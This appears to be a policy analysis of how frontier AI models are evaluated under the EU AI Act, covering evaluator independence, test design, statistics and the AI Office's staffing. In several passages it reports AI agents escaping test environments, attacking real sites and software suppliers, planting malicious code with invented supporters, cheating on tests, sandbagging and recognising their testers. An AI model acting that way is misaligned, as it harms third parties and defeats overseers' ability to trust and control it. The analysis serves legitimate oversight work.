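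Members of the scientific panel may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A strict ban on recent contracts would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Panel member Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for several leading developers. An organisation's own contracts would raise further questions if the Commission wanted it to evaluate a model. Developers' competitors and the public may distrust the results if the Commission accepts such ties too readily, but if it rejects them all, it may have to rely on academics who have never tested a model with its safeguards removed.

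Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and maintain suitable security throughout the appointment. A developer can object in writing if it believes an expert lacks the necessary independence or skill, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment if the expert's circumstances cast serious doubt on their independence, if their security measures fail, or if the developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that they don't meet the criteria. The high standard for objections makes it harder for a developer to delay an evaluation by challenging every expert.

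### Evaluators that developers engage

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The Code is voluntary, so a developer that hasn't signed can try to show in another way that it meets its duties under the Act.

The requirement has two exceptions. First, a developer does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed or one with an established record on the market. The developer must have no reason to expect a higher risk from the new model, and the new model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks. Second, a developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. It must then take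 the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

External evaluators should receive adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to signals from its internal calculations. The developer may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. "Adequate" time means enough to design, run and analyse the tests, but the Code sets no binding minimum, so developers and evaluators may disagree about how long that is.

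| | Independent expert | External evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | The Commission | The developer |
| Works under | Article 92 of the Act | An agreement with the developer, as the Code asks |
| Access | Set by the Commission's decision | Negotiated with the developer |
| If access is too limited | The Commission can fine the developer | The evaluator can report the limits or decline the work |
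| Results go to | The Commission | The developer, which passes on available reports to the AI Office |

The AI Office is trying to make the quality of external evaluators easier to judge. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should know the subject, be skilled at testing, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

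Financial independence is particularly hard to define because developers often choose and pay their own evaluators. A large testing company might get 5% of its income from one developer, while a small organisation might get 60% from the same developer. The small organisation has more to lose by reporting unfavourable results, even if its staff know more about the risk. Workshop participants suggested clarifying the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office describes its position as provisional.

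The Office is also considering embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators would work inside a company for an extended period, with access to internal models, staff and documents similar to an employee's. They might notice that the company had changed its training method or ignored an incident, which a four-week test of a finished model could easily miss. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on the subject in January 2027.

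The Office's open questions for the workshop include whether a regulator should grade embedded evaluators, how long the work should last, and who should settle disputes about its scope. The Office also asks when a developer may delay or redact a report, and whether evaluators should have to wait before taking a job at a company they have examined. Without a waiting period, an evaluator who hoped to join the company might hesitate to criticise it.

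### One imagined release

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code plans to release a new frontier model in the EU. It hires an external evaluator, who spends four weeks testing a version without safeguards and finds that it completes 12 of 40 simulated attacks on company networks. The developer adds a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. The evaluator has two days left to test the filter and finds no way round it. The developer then releases the model and sends the AI Office a report that includes the evaluator's findings.

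Unit A3 compares these findings with the cyber consortium's methods, sees that two days was too short to test the filter properly, and asks the consortium for an assessment. Meanwhile, independent researchers publish a method that gets past the filter in about half of their attempts. A member of the scientific panel drafts a qualified alert, 31 members approve it, and within two weeks the Office decides to act.

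The Commission can now order access to the model and appoint an independent expert. It might want to appoint the consortium, which has already built suitable tests, but it would first have to examine Capgemini's contracts with developers. If the expert finds, for example, that the filter fails in 45 of 100 attempts, the Commission can ask the developer to strengthen the filter or restrict the model, and check later whether the change worked.

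The developer would not need an external evaluator if it classed the model as similarly safe to its predecessor, and the Office might accept that judgement until the model caused trouble. Even with an external evaluator, the filter might not be tested properly, though both the evaluator and the Office acted reasonably. The evaluator might see that the filter needed more testing but assume that the Office would do it, while the Office relied on the evaluator's good result.

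Confidentiality creates another problem. If a member of the scientific panel also works for the external evaluator, they may learn about a weakness that their contract forbids them to disclose. They couldn't use it in an alert, and the other members might not know to look for it. The AI Office could ask the developer for the information, but only if something else had made it suspicious. Agreements with external evaluators could solve this by allowing them to report serious risks directly to the Office.

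Risks that cross the boundaries between contracts may be the hardest to assign. Suppose an agent built on the new model escapes a test environment by exploiting a flaw in the environment's software, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The cyber contractor can test whether the model can find such flaws, and the loss-of-control contractor can test whether it tries to leave without being told to. Either test alone could give a reassuring result, because a skilled model may never try to escape in a short test, and a model that tries may lack the skill when it has only simple tools. Someone has to test the skill and the tendency to escape together, with realistic tools and enough time. Unit A3 is the most natural choice because it is responsible for systemic risks as a whole.

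## How a frontier model is tested, and what a result can prove

An evaluation of a frontier model starts with a feared harm and usually ends with a number, such as the share of attempts in which the model succeeded. In between, the evaluators choose tasks that represent the harm, measure how well people do them, try to get the model's best performance, and repeat the test. They then test the safeguards separately and report the results. Their choices at each step can change the number.

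In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by having it attack a simulated company network. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts.

### Choosing the tasks

The harm in this case is a cyberattack that a model carries out largely by itself. Evaluators cannot try this on a real company, so they need a substitute. The simplest is a capture-the-flag task, a puzzle in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These puzzles are easy to repeat, and evaluators can check the retrieved text to see whether the model succeeded. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

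Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. A model that completed each of 32 independent steps 95% of the time would finish all of them in only 19% of attempts. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. Counting completed steps also lets evaluators compare models that never finish. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

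The simulation is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

A human baseline shows how demanding the task is. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, but it hasn't measured this. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, for its collection of shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Other experts might have been faster or slower, and AISI has few timings for the longest tasks. Models also struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily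 complete others that people find hard. A model that completes a 20-hour task therefore can't necessarily do everything a person could do in 20 hours.

### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full capabilities. Attackers may have months to discover what works, while evaluators often have weeks. If evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, the results reflect their own limits as much as the model's.

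Elicitation depends largely on computing power. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and evaluators limit how many it can use in each attempt. AISI set the limit at 100 million for The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so a better-funded attacker might have got further with it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study for AISI by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), measured how much such limits matter. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). They raised the token limits, let models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed them to submit more than one answer. For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they compared results at the largest budget in common use with results at their own larger budget.

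| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
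| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. Even so, the table shows that no single token budget suits every test. On the capture-the-flag puzzles, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. A small fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, and make progress look slower than it is. AISI nevertheless limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks cyber progress over time, because without the limit the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a trend. A low limit is reasonable for comparing models, but it gives a poor estimate of a model's maximum ability.

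Generous test conditions can also overstate a model's ability. In half of the main study's runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, repeated answers raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points, compared with nine without it. Such feedback is fairly realistic in hacking, where an attacker soon sees whether a break-in has worked. Someone trying to grow a pathogen might wait weeks to find out, so the same protocol could overstate how much a model would help them.

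### What ten attempts can show

A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next under identical conditions, because its output varies by chance. Evaluators repeat the test to estimate the underlying success rate, but the estimate is still very rough after ten attempts.

Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval, which contains the success rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%, so the model might succeed anywhere from once in fifteen attempts to nearly two times in three. At the lower end, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare.

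In May AISI reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model took over the network in six of ten attempts. The interval for that result is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first interval.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could have produced the difference. If the two versions were equally good, the nine successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts, and the split would be at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time. This gives a p-value of 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts with each version. At up to 100 million tokens an attempt, one such comparison could use eight to ten billion tokens.

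A high p-value does not show that the versions were equally good, and other evidence suggests that the newer one was better. It completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the earlier version as very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and the later one as much better at writing code that exploits flaws. GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The difference did not show up on some benchmarks because both models scored close to the maximum.

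The average number of steps completed uses more of the data than a count of finished attempts, but the 32 steps of one attempt are not 32 independent trials, because a model that gets stuck on step 10 may never reach the rest.

### Testing the safeguards

Once evaluators have measured a model's abilities with its safeguards removed or weakened, they restore the safeguards and try to get past them, which is called red-teaming. The first test measures what the model can do, and red-teaming measures how well the safeguards prevent misuse. A highly capable model may be harder to misuse than a weak one that answers every dangerous request it can.

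Government units have tested safeguards separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company worked with AISI and CAISI to red-team its protections against biological misuse. CAISI is the American evaluation unit, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Proving that a safeguard rarely fails takes far more attempts than showing that a model can do something. Suppose a filter blocks every one of *n* requests for help with hacking. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 requests. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* attempts without a failure is about 3/*n*.

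| Result | Failure rate that the result makes implausible |
|---|---|
| 10 attempts, no failures | Above 26% |
| 299 attempts, no failures | Above 1% |
| 473 attempts, one failure | Above 1% |
| About 3,000 attempts, no failures | Above 0.1% |

The rule of three is too crude for ten attempts, so the first row uses the exact calculation.

A failure rate below 1% may still be too high, since attackers can try again. If a filter fails 0.5% of the time, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

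The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those an attacker would send. An evaluator learns little more from three hundred rewordings of one question than from a single question. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single requests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model may refuse at first and then comply after the user reframes the request several times.

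Attackers also share what works. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for many different requests. A filter that stops every request one day could fail most of the time the next if someone publishes such a method. Evaluators should therefore also record how long skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak.

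### How the four risks differ

The same procedure applies to all four risks named in the Code of Practice, but the substitute tasks resemble the real harm more closely for some risks than for others.

| Risk | Tasks that can stand for the harm | Comparison | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Questions about laboratory methods, planning and troubleshooting | Experts with doctorates, or novices without the model | Whether someone could carry out the work |
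| Cyber offence | Puzzles and simulated networks | Time that human experts need | Whether the attack would get past active defenders |
| Loss of control | Copying itself, leaving a test environment, sabotaging research | Expert performance for skills, the model's instructions for behaviour | How often the model would do it outside a test |
| Harmful manipulation | Conversations with volunteers | Volunteers who talked to a person or to nobody | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it extends to harmful acts |

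Cyber tests can be the most realistic, because a simulated computer works much like a real one. Chemical and biological tests mostly measure only what a model knows. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, which it developed with the American unit. Experts wrote its 600 questions, which have both harmless and dangerous uses. The questions are kept secret so that developers cannot train on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models, which were typically right about half the time, while the best scored roughly 67%.

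A score of 67% does not measure uplift, which is how much a novice gains from using the model. To measure that, evaluators would have to give some novices the model and others only ordinary sources, then compare how far each group got with a harmless substitute task. DualChem does offer some evidence about safeguards. Models answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

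To assess the risk of loss of control, evaluators have to measure both what a model can do and what it tends to do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the first, including simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. It found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. To measure a model's tendencies, evaluators give agents an opportunity to exceed their instructions and watch what they do. In September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models did. Human performance is not a useful baseline for this behaviour, because the agent should not have done it.

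Testing whether a model can manipulate people requires human participants. In December 2025, *Science* published large experiments by AISI on how AI models persuade people. In a typical design, volunteers state their opinion, talk to a model, and state their opinion again, while a control group does something else. This measures changes of opinion directly. But researchers can't ethically talk volunteers into seriously harmful decisions, so they study milder topics and have to guess how far the results apply to more harmful manipulation.

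### Why a failed test is weak evidence of safety

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a success as a lower bound on ability, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. A failure does not set an upper bound. In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so the test revealed almost nothing about its ability to attack the equipment. A month later, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower three times.

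A capable model may fail a test because its token budget is too small, or because evaluators have too little time or access to the wrong version. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After more analysis, its team combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. If the team had stopped earlier, it might have reported the flaws as harmless. Testing the public version, with its safeguards on, can also mislead evaluators, because the model may refuse to do something it is able to do.

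Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to correct for. It could lead the model to behave better than usual or to hide an ability (sandbagging). In April 2026 AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. The experiment shows that an agent can recognise its tester, but not how often models change their behaviour as a result.

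A model that believes it is being tested may also behave worse. If it mistakes a real website for part of an exercise, it may attack the site without its usual restraint. Bad behaviour in an obviously artificial test is therefore also uncertain evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Evaluators have several partial remedies. They can remove names and other clues, make test tasks resemble ordinary work, and compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use. With deeper access, they can look for signs in the model's internal calculations that it recognises the test, or train it further on a task to see whether a hidden ability appears. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model can still pass all of these checks and behave differently after release.

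Successful results also need checking, because models sometimes cheat. AISI examined five OpenAI and Anthropic models for shortcuts such as looking up the answer online or attacking the software that runs the test. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models cheated in between 7.8% of runs, for Mythos Preview, and 14.1%, for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor could have missed some cases. Asking the models about their actions didn't help much to detect cheating, because they described those actions as wrong less than half the time.

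A success sets a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model solved the task that the evaluators meant to set. If the model found the answer on the internet, the result shows only that it can search the internet. Evaluators therefore read the transcripts, the records of what the model did, before they count a success. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that pass rates don't show how a model solved a task, and that bugs in the test software can distort the result.

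A useful report therefore gives the model version, the token budget, the tools, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and any cheating, as well as the score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing performance as a curve over a range of budgets, which would let readers see whether a model was still improving when the test stopped.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. It counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project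 and invented people to argue for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately left the internet open, so the agents had not broken out of their test environment. In some runs the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, which may have led agents to try forbidden ones. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

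AISI had already seen a smaller warning. On 21 July it published a study of cheating. The Decoder's account of the study mentions a model that used an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems during a task that a mistake had made unsolvable. The unauthorised actions in the larger incident began four days after the study was published.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. An ordinary confidence interval would be wrong for that figure because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

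AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three changes and could resume most evaluations. It now controls internet access more tightly, monitors these tests while they run, and designs them differently. In the incident report, it had also promised further checks that each task has a permitted solution.

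Developers had similar trouble with tests that outside companies ran for them. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems. In a separate case, a test environment that the testing company Irregular ran for OpenAI was connected to the internet by mistake. The name of an invented target matched a real website, and the model attacked the real site. According to the SC Media opinion column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to one faulty test scenario. Irregular fixed the fault and has since worked on documenting its set-ups, sharing evidence after an incident, and rechecking its environments.

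Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. If such cases occurred at random, a test of 300 runs would have less than a 1% chance of including one. But they depended on a faulty set-up, so checking each environment before use is likely to prevent more of them than counting clean runs.

OpenAI also had failures in its own environments, including the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October without giving them access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents now use an offline collection of web pages, and that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluations. Isolation is hard to achieve. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, and its testing agents found weaknesses in almost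 all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

Governments have since turned these lessons into voluntary guidance. On 16 October, three American agencies published ten practices for handling such incidents. They include limiting agents to approved network addresses, testing the monitors, and planning how to shut agents down, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, warns evaluators against relying only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards.

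Tighter containment can make a test understate an agent's abilities. An agent without internet access cannot download the tools a real attacker would use, so it may fail a task it could otherwise complete. Evaluators can replace part of what it loses with copies of websites and software, but they have to predict what the agent will need.

### From a score to a breach of the Act

Suppose the Commission orders access to a model, and its independent expert repeats the network attack. The model succeeds in six of ten attempts, whereas the developer had reported three. As with the two versions of Mythos Preview, chance could easily explain the gap, so the Commission could not accuse the developer of understating the risk. If the developer had reported no successes, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The developer might still have an innocent explanation, such as having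 tested an earlier checkpoint or used a smaller token budget.

The Commission would first have to show that the result is sound. The expert must have tested the version that the developer supplies in the EU, or one that legally counts as the same model. The transcripts should show that the model didn't cheat, and the method should be clear enough that the developer can challenge it.

The Commission would then have to connect the result to a systemic risk. A takeover of an undefended simulated network does not prove that the model could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Commission would need evidence on how many real networks are similarly weak, who can use the model, and whether its safeguards hold. It would also have to consider whether defenders can use the model to fix their systems first.

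That evidence might give the Commission the "serious and substantiated concern" it needs to order measures under Article 93. It would not have to prove that the developer did anything wrong. The Act does not say how strong the evidence must be, so the first disputes will probably go to court.

A developer can be fined only for intentionally or negligently breaching a duty, and the Act neither prohibits dangerous abilities nor sets a maximum test score. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art. Deciding whether a fine is justified therefore means comparing what the developer did with what a careful developer would have done at the time.

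Suppose the developer allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and concluded that its model could not take over a network. Early in 2025, it might have defended that limit as normal practice. The limit became harder to defend in March 2026. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published that month by AISI and the testing company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit to compare models over time, but it acknowledges that the limit understates their abilities. AISI's practice would therefore be poor support for a claim that the developer's model is safe.

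The state of the art is also unsettled. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes that the institute work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. Until such standards exist, the Commission can use the Code of Practice as a guide to what careful developers do. A signatory that released a model without external evaluation, and did not qualify for an exception, would struggle to show that it had met its duties, although breaking the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act.

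Evidence of negligence is more likely to come from the developer's files than from a new test. An internal result of eight successes in ten, or an engineer's email warning that the budget was too small, would show what the company knew before release. The Commission can ask for such documents under Article 91. If a developer fails to report a serious incident, keeps no record of its evaluations or refuses access, the Commission can prove the breach without a test score or a finding on how dangerous the model is.

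## What an evaluation body needs

To judge whether a developer tested its model carefully enough, the Commission needs people who have run such tests themselves. They need computers, secure premises and timely access to the model, and the body they work for needs legal authority, stable funding and independence from developers. Strength in one area does little to make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent staff cannot test a model they cannot access, and a body with full access may misread its results if it has no specialists.

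### Technical staff and specialists in each risk

An authority without technical staff has to take a developer's results on trust. If the developer reports that its model never completed a simulated attack, a lawyer can check that the report is complete, but someone who has built such tests will ask about the token budget, tools and model version. Technical staff also build and check the test environments, where one wrong setting can send an agent to a real website.

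An evaluation body also needs specialists in each risk. A software engineer might find a model's instructions for growing a bacterium convincing, while a microbiologist would see that the culture would die within a day. Working alone, the engineer could overstate the risk, and the microbiologist could understate it because she may not know how to get the model's best performance.

An evaluation body needs a wide range of skills. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice from July, lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including machine-learning engineers, security experts, social scientists who can run experiments, and people who know one risk well, such as loss of control. The notice covers about 40 posts in total, which are also open to lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. If half go to technology specialists, the Office will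 gain an average of two per speciality, and one resignation will halve the gain in that field.

### What the EU's staff figures count

Published figures for the EU's evaluation staff count different groups. The Croatian news site tportal, relaying a report by Politico, put the AI Office's safety unit, A3, at 37 officials in the summer of 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The gap between the two figures for the safety unit could reflect departures, or staff who are not officials.

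According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the compliance unit together employed 71 people in the summer of 2026. Subtracting the safety unit's staff leaves a little over 30 people in compliance.

The figure of 38 additional staff has a different origin. AP reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the AI Office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, and Fortune (2026) carried the same story. The number matches the financial statement that the Commission attached to its AI Omnibus proposal, which is on the Council of the EU's website. The Commission estimated that it needed 53 full-time posts and could fill 15 by moving existing staff, but would need new people for the other 38.

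Those 53 posts are for the Office's new work on AI systems, such as supervising chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for setting up the Union-level sandbox. It seems very likely that AP's 38 are the same posts, in which case they will add little to the testing of models. They may also overlap with the 40 posts in the recruitment notice, so adding the two figures could count some people twice.

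The EU's team for frontier models has about 40 people, and not all of them run tests. The team also talks with developers and reviews their documents.

### The three units compared

The AISI figures and the EU pay and budget figures come from Transformer's September 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Dashes mark missing figures.

| | AI Office safety unit | UK AISI | CAISI (United States) |
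|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 40 (mid-2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | — |
| Technical staff | A majority | About 90 | — |
| Initial budget | €46.5 million for the whole AI Office | £100 million | — |
| Computing | Secure test environments under construction in September 2026 | Enough for cyber tests that use up to 100 million tokens per attempt | — |
| Pay | About $55,000 to $120,000 a year at the Office, with little tax | Above normal civil service rates | — |
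| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs | — |
| Power to demand a model | Yes, through a Commission decision | No | No |
| Usual way to get access | Dialogue, with a binding decision in reserve | Agreement with the developer | Agreement with the developer |

On these figures, AISI has at least twice as many technical staff as the EU's safety unit, partly because it also does research that the AI Act does not ask the Office to do. AISI's job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, describes it as the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind. This is recruitment language, but the comparison with the EU supports it.

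The UK built its evaluation capacity first and has a larger team than the EU. Its legal position is weaker because it still has no law that obliges developers to cooperate.

### Why the AI Office struggles to hire

Pay is the most obvious problem. The EU salaries in the table are good by the standards of universities and most industries, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, over eight times the top of the EU range. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to offer more.

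The Commission also recruits from a small pool. Applicants must be EU citizens, and Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that few Europeans have the right skills. Many of those with the skills have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Political pressure to balance 27 nationalities narrows the choice further. Baneth doubted that there was a fixed rule on balance, but the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a July vacancy notice for the compliance unit, refers to a list of under-represented member states. The Commission therefore keeps track of nationality, though it is unclear how much this affects a particular appointment.

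The procedure is also slow. Under the 2026 notice, a machine-learning engineer must register in a database run by the EU's personnel selection office and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. She must know two official EU languages and pass a computer-based multiple-choice test. The Commission may then call her to an interview, but passing the test does not entitle her to a job. Such procedures take months, and some candidates accept other offers while they wait.

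An engineer who is hired gets a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Someone with a permanent job may not want to take that risk. The six-year limit also forces the Office to let experienced people go just as they become most useful. At least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that the British government had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy.

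The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until Matthieu Delescluse was appointed in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Lucilla Sioli, who heads the Office, also ran the unit during that time. Delescluse has two decades of experience in digital policy and a doctorate in neuroscience, but has not worked directly on AI safety. Simon Möller, who leads the technical side of AI safety, came from Google.

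The Office was also slow to find a Lead Scientific Adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty a year later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the new adviser.

The leadership gaps are therefore closed, and the Office has grown. In September 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, but by mid-2026 it had just over 140. The terms of employment have changed much less. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, an AI policy organisation, still calls for competitive pay and secure contracts.

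### How many evaluators the EU would need

A rough calculation shows how much testing a unit of 40 people could do. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Assume that developers release 20 models with systemic risk a year, that the unit tests each one for four risks, and that each test takes 12 person-weeks, for example three people working for four weeks:

20 releases × 4 risks × 12 person-weeks = 960 person-weeks

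If each evaluator works 44 weeks a year after leave and public holidays, the unit would need about 22 full-time evaluators to cover the 960 person-weeks (960 ÷ 44), not counting the work of building new tests.

Some of these assumptions are based on evidence. The Code of Practice names four risks. Virkkunen said about ten companies received safety questions in August 2026, so 20 releases would mean two per company. Two per company may be too low, since Anthropic alone produced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 between April and September. The 12 person-weeks per test are a guess. If a test took six, 11 evaluators would be enough.

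| Assumptions | Person-weeks a year | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 20 releases, four risks | 960 | 22 |
| 20 releases, five risks (adding the sociotechnical risks in the Commission's tender) | 1,200 | 27 |
| 40 releases, four risks | 1,920 | 44 |
| 20 releases, four risks, half of them updates that need 3 person-weeks per risk | 600 | 14 |
| 40 releases, four risks, half of them such updates | 1,200 | 27 |

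In the basic case, testing would take more than half of the safety unit's staff. If releases doubled, it would need more people than the unit has. Shorter tests for minor updates would help a great deal, but the unit would have to decide which updates were minor before testing them. This is risky because a small change in training can remove a safeguard.

Annual averages also hide the busiest periods. If five models came out in the same month, testing them would take 240 person-weeks, or about 11 weeks for a team of 22. Finishing in six weeks would take 40 people. The Office could bring in contractors for these peaks, or test the models that seem most dangerous first and let the others wait.

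Evaluators also need colleagues who negotiate access, check documents and bring cases, so proposals for total staff are much higher. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The two units would have about 111 staff by the end of 2027 if the Commission filled all 40 advertised posts and nobody left.

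Salaries for the evaluators would not be a large expense. The Omnibus financial statement budgets about €2.6 million for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts over six months, or about €110,000 per post per year. At that rate, 22 evaluators would cost €2.4 million a year. Even at double the rate, the total would be below €5 million. The limits on what the Commission may offer are a bigger obstacle for this team than the cost.

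### Computing power

Evaluators who lack computing power will find out only what a model can do on a small token budget. In its simulated network attack, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Fifty attempts with each of 20 models a year would take up to 100 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of €5 per million tokens, this one test would cost up to €500,000 a year. The Omnibus statement sets aside €500,000 a year for the operating costs of the Office's new work on AI systems.

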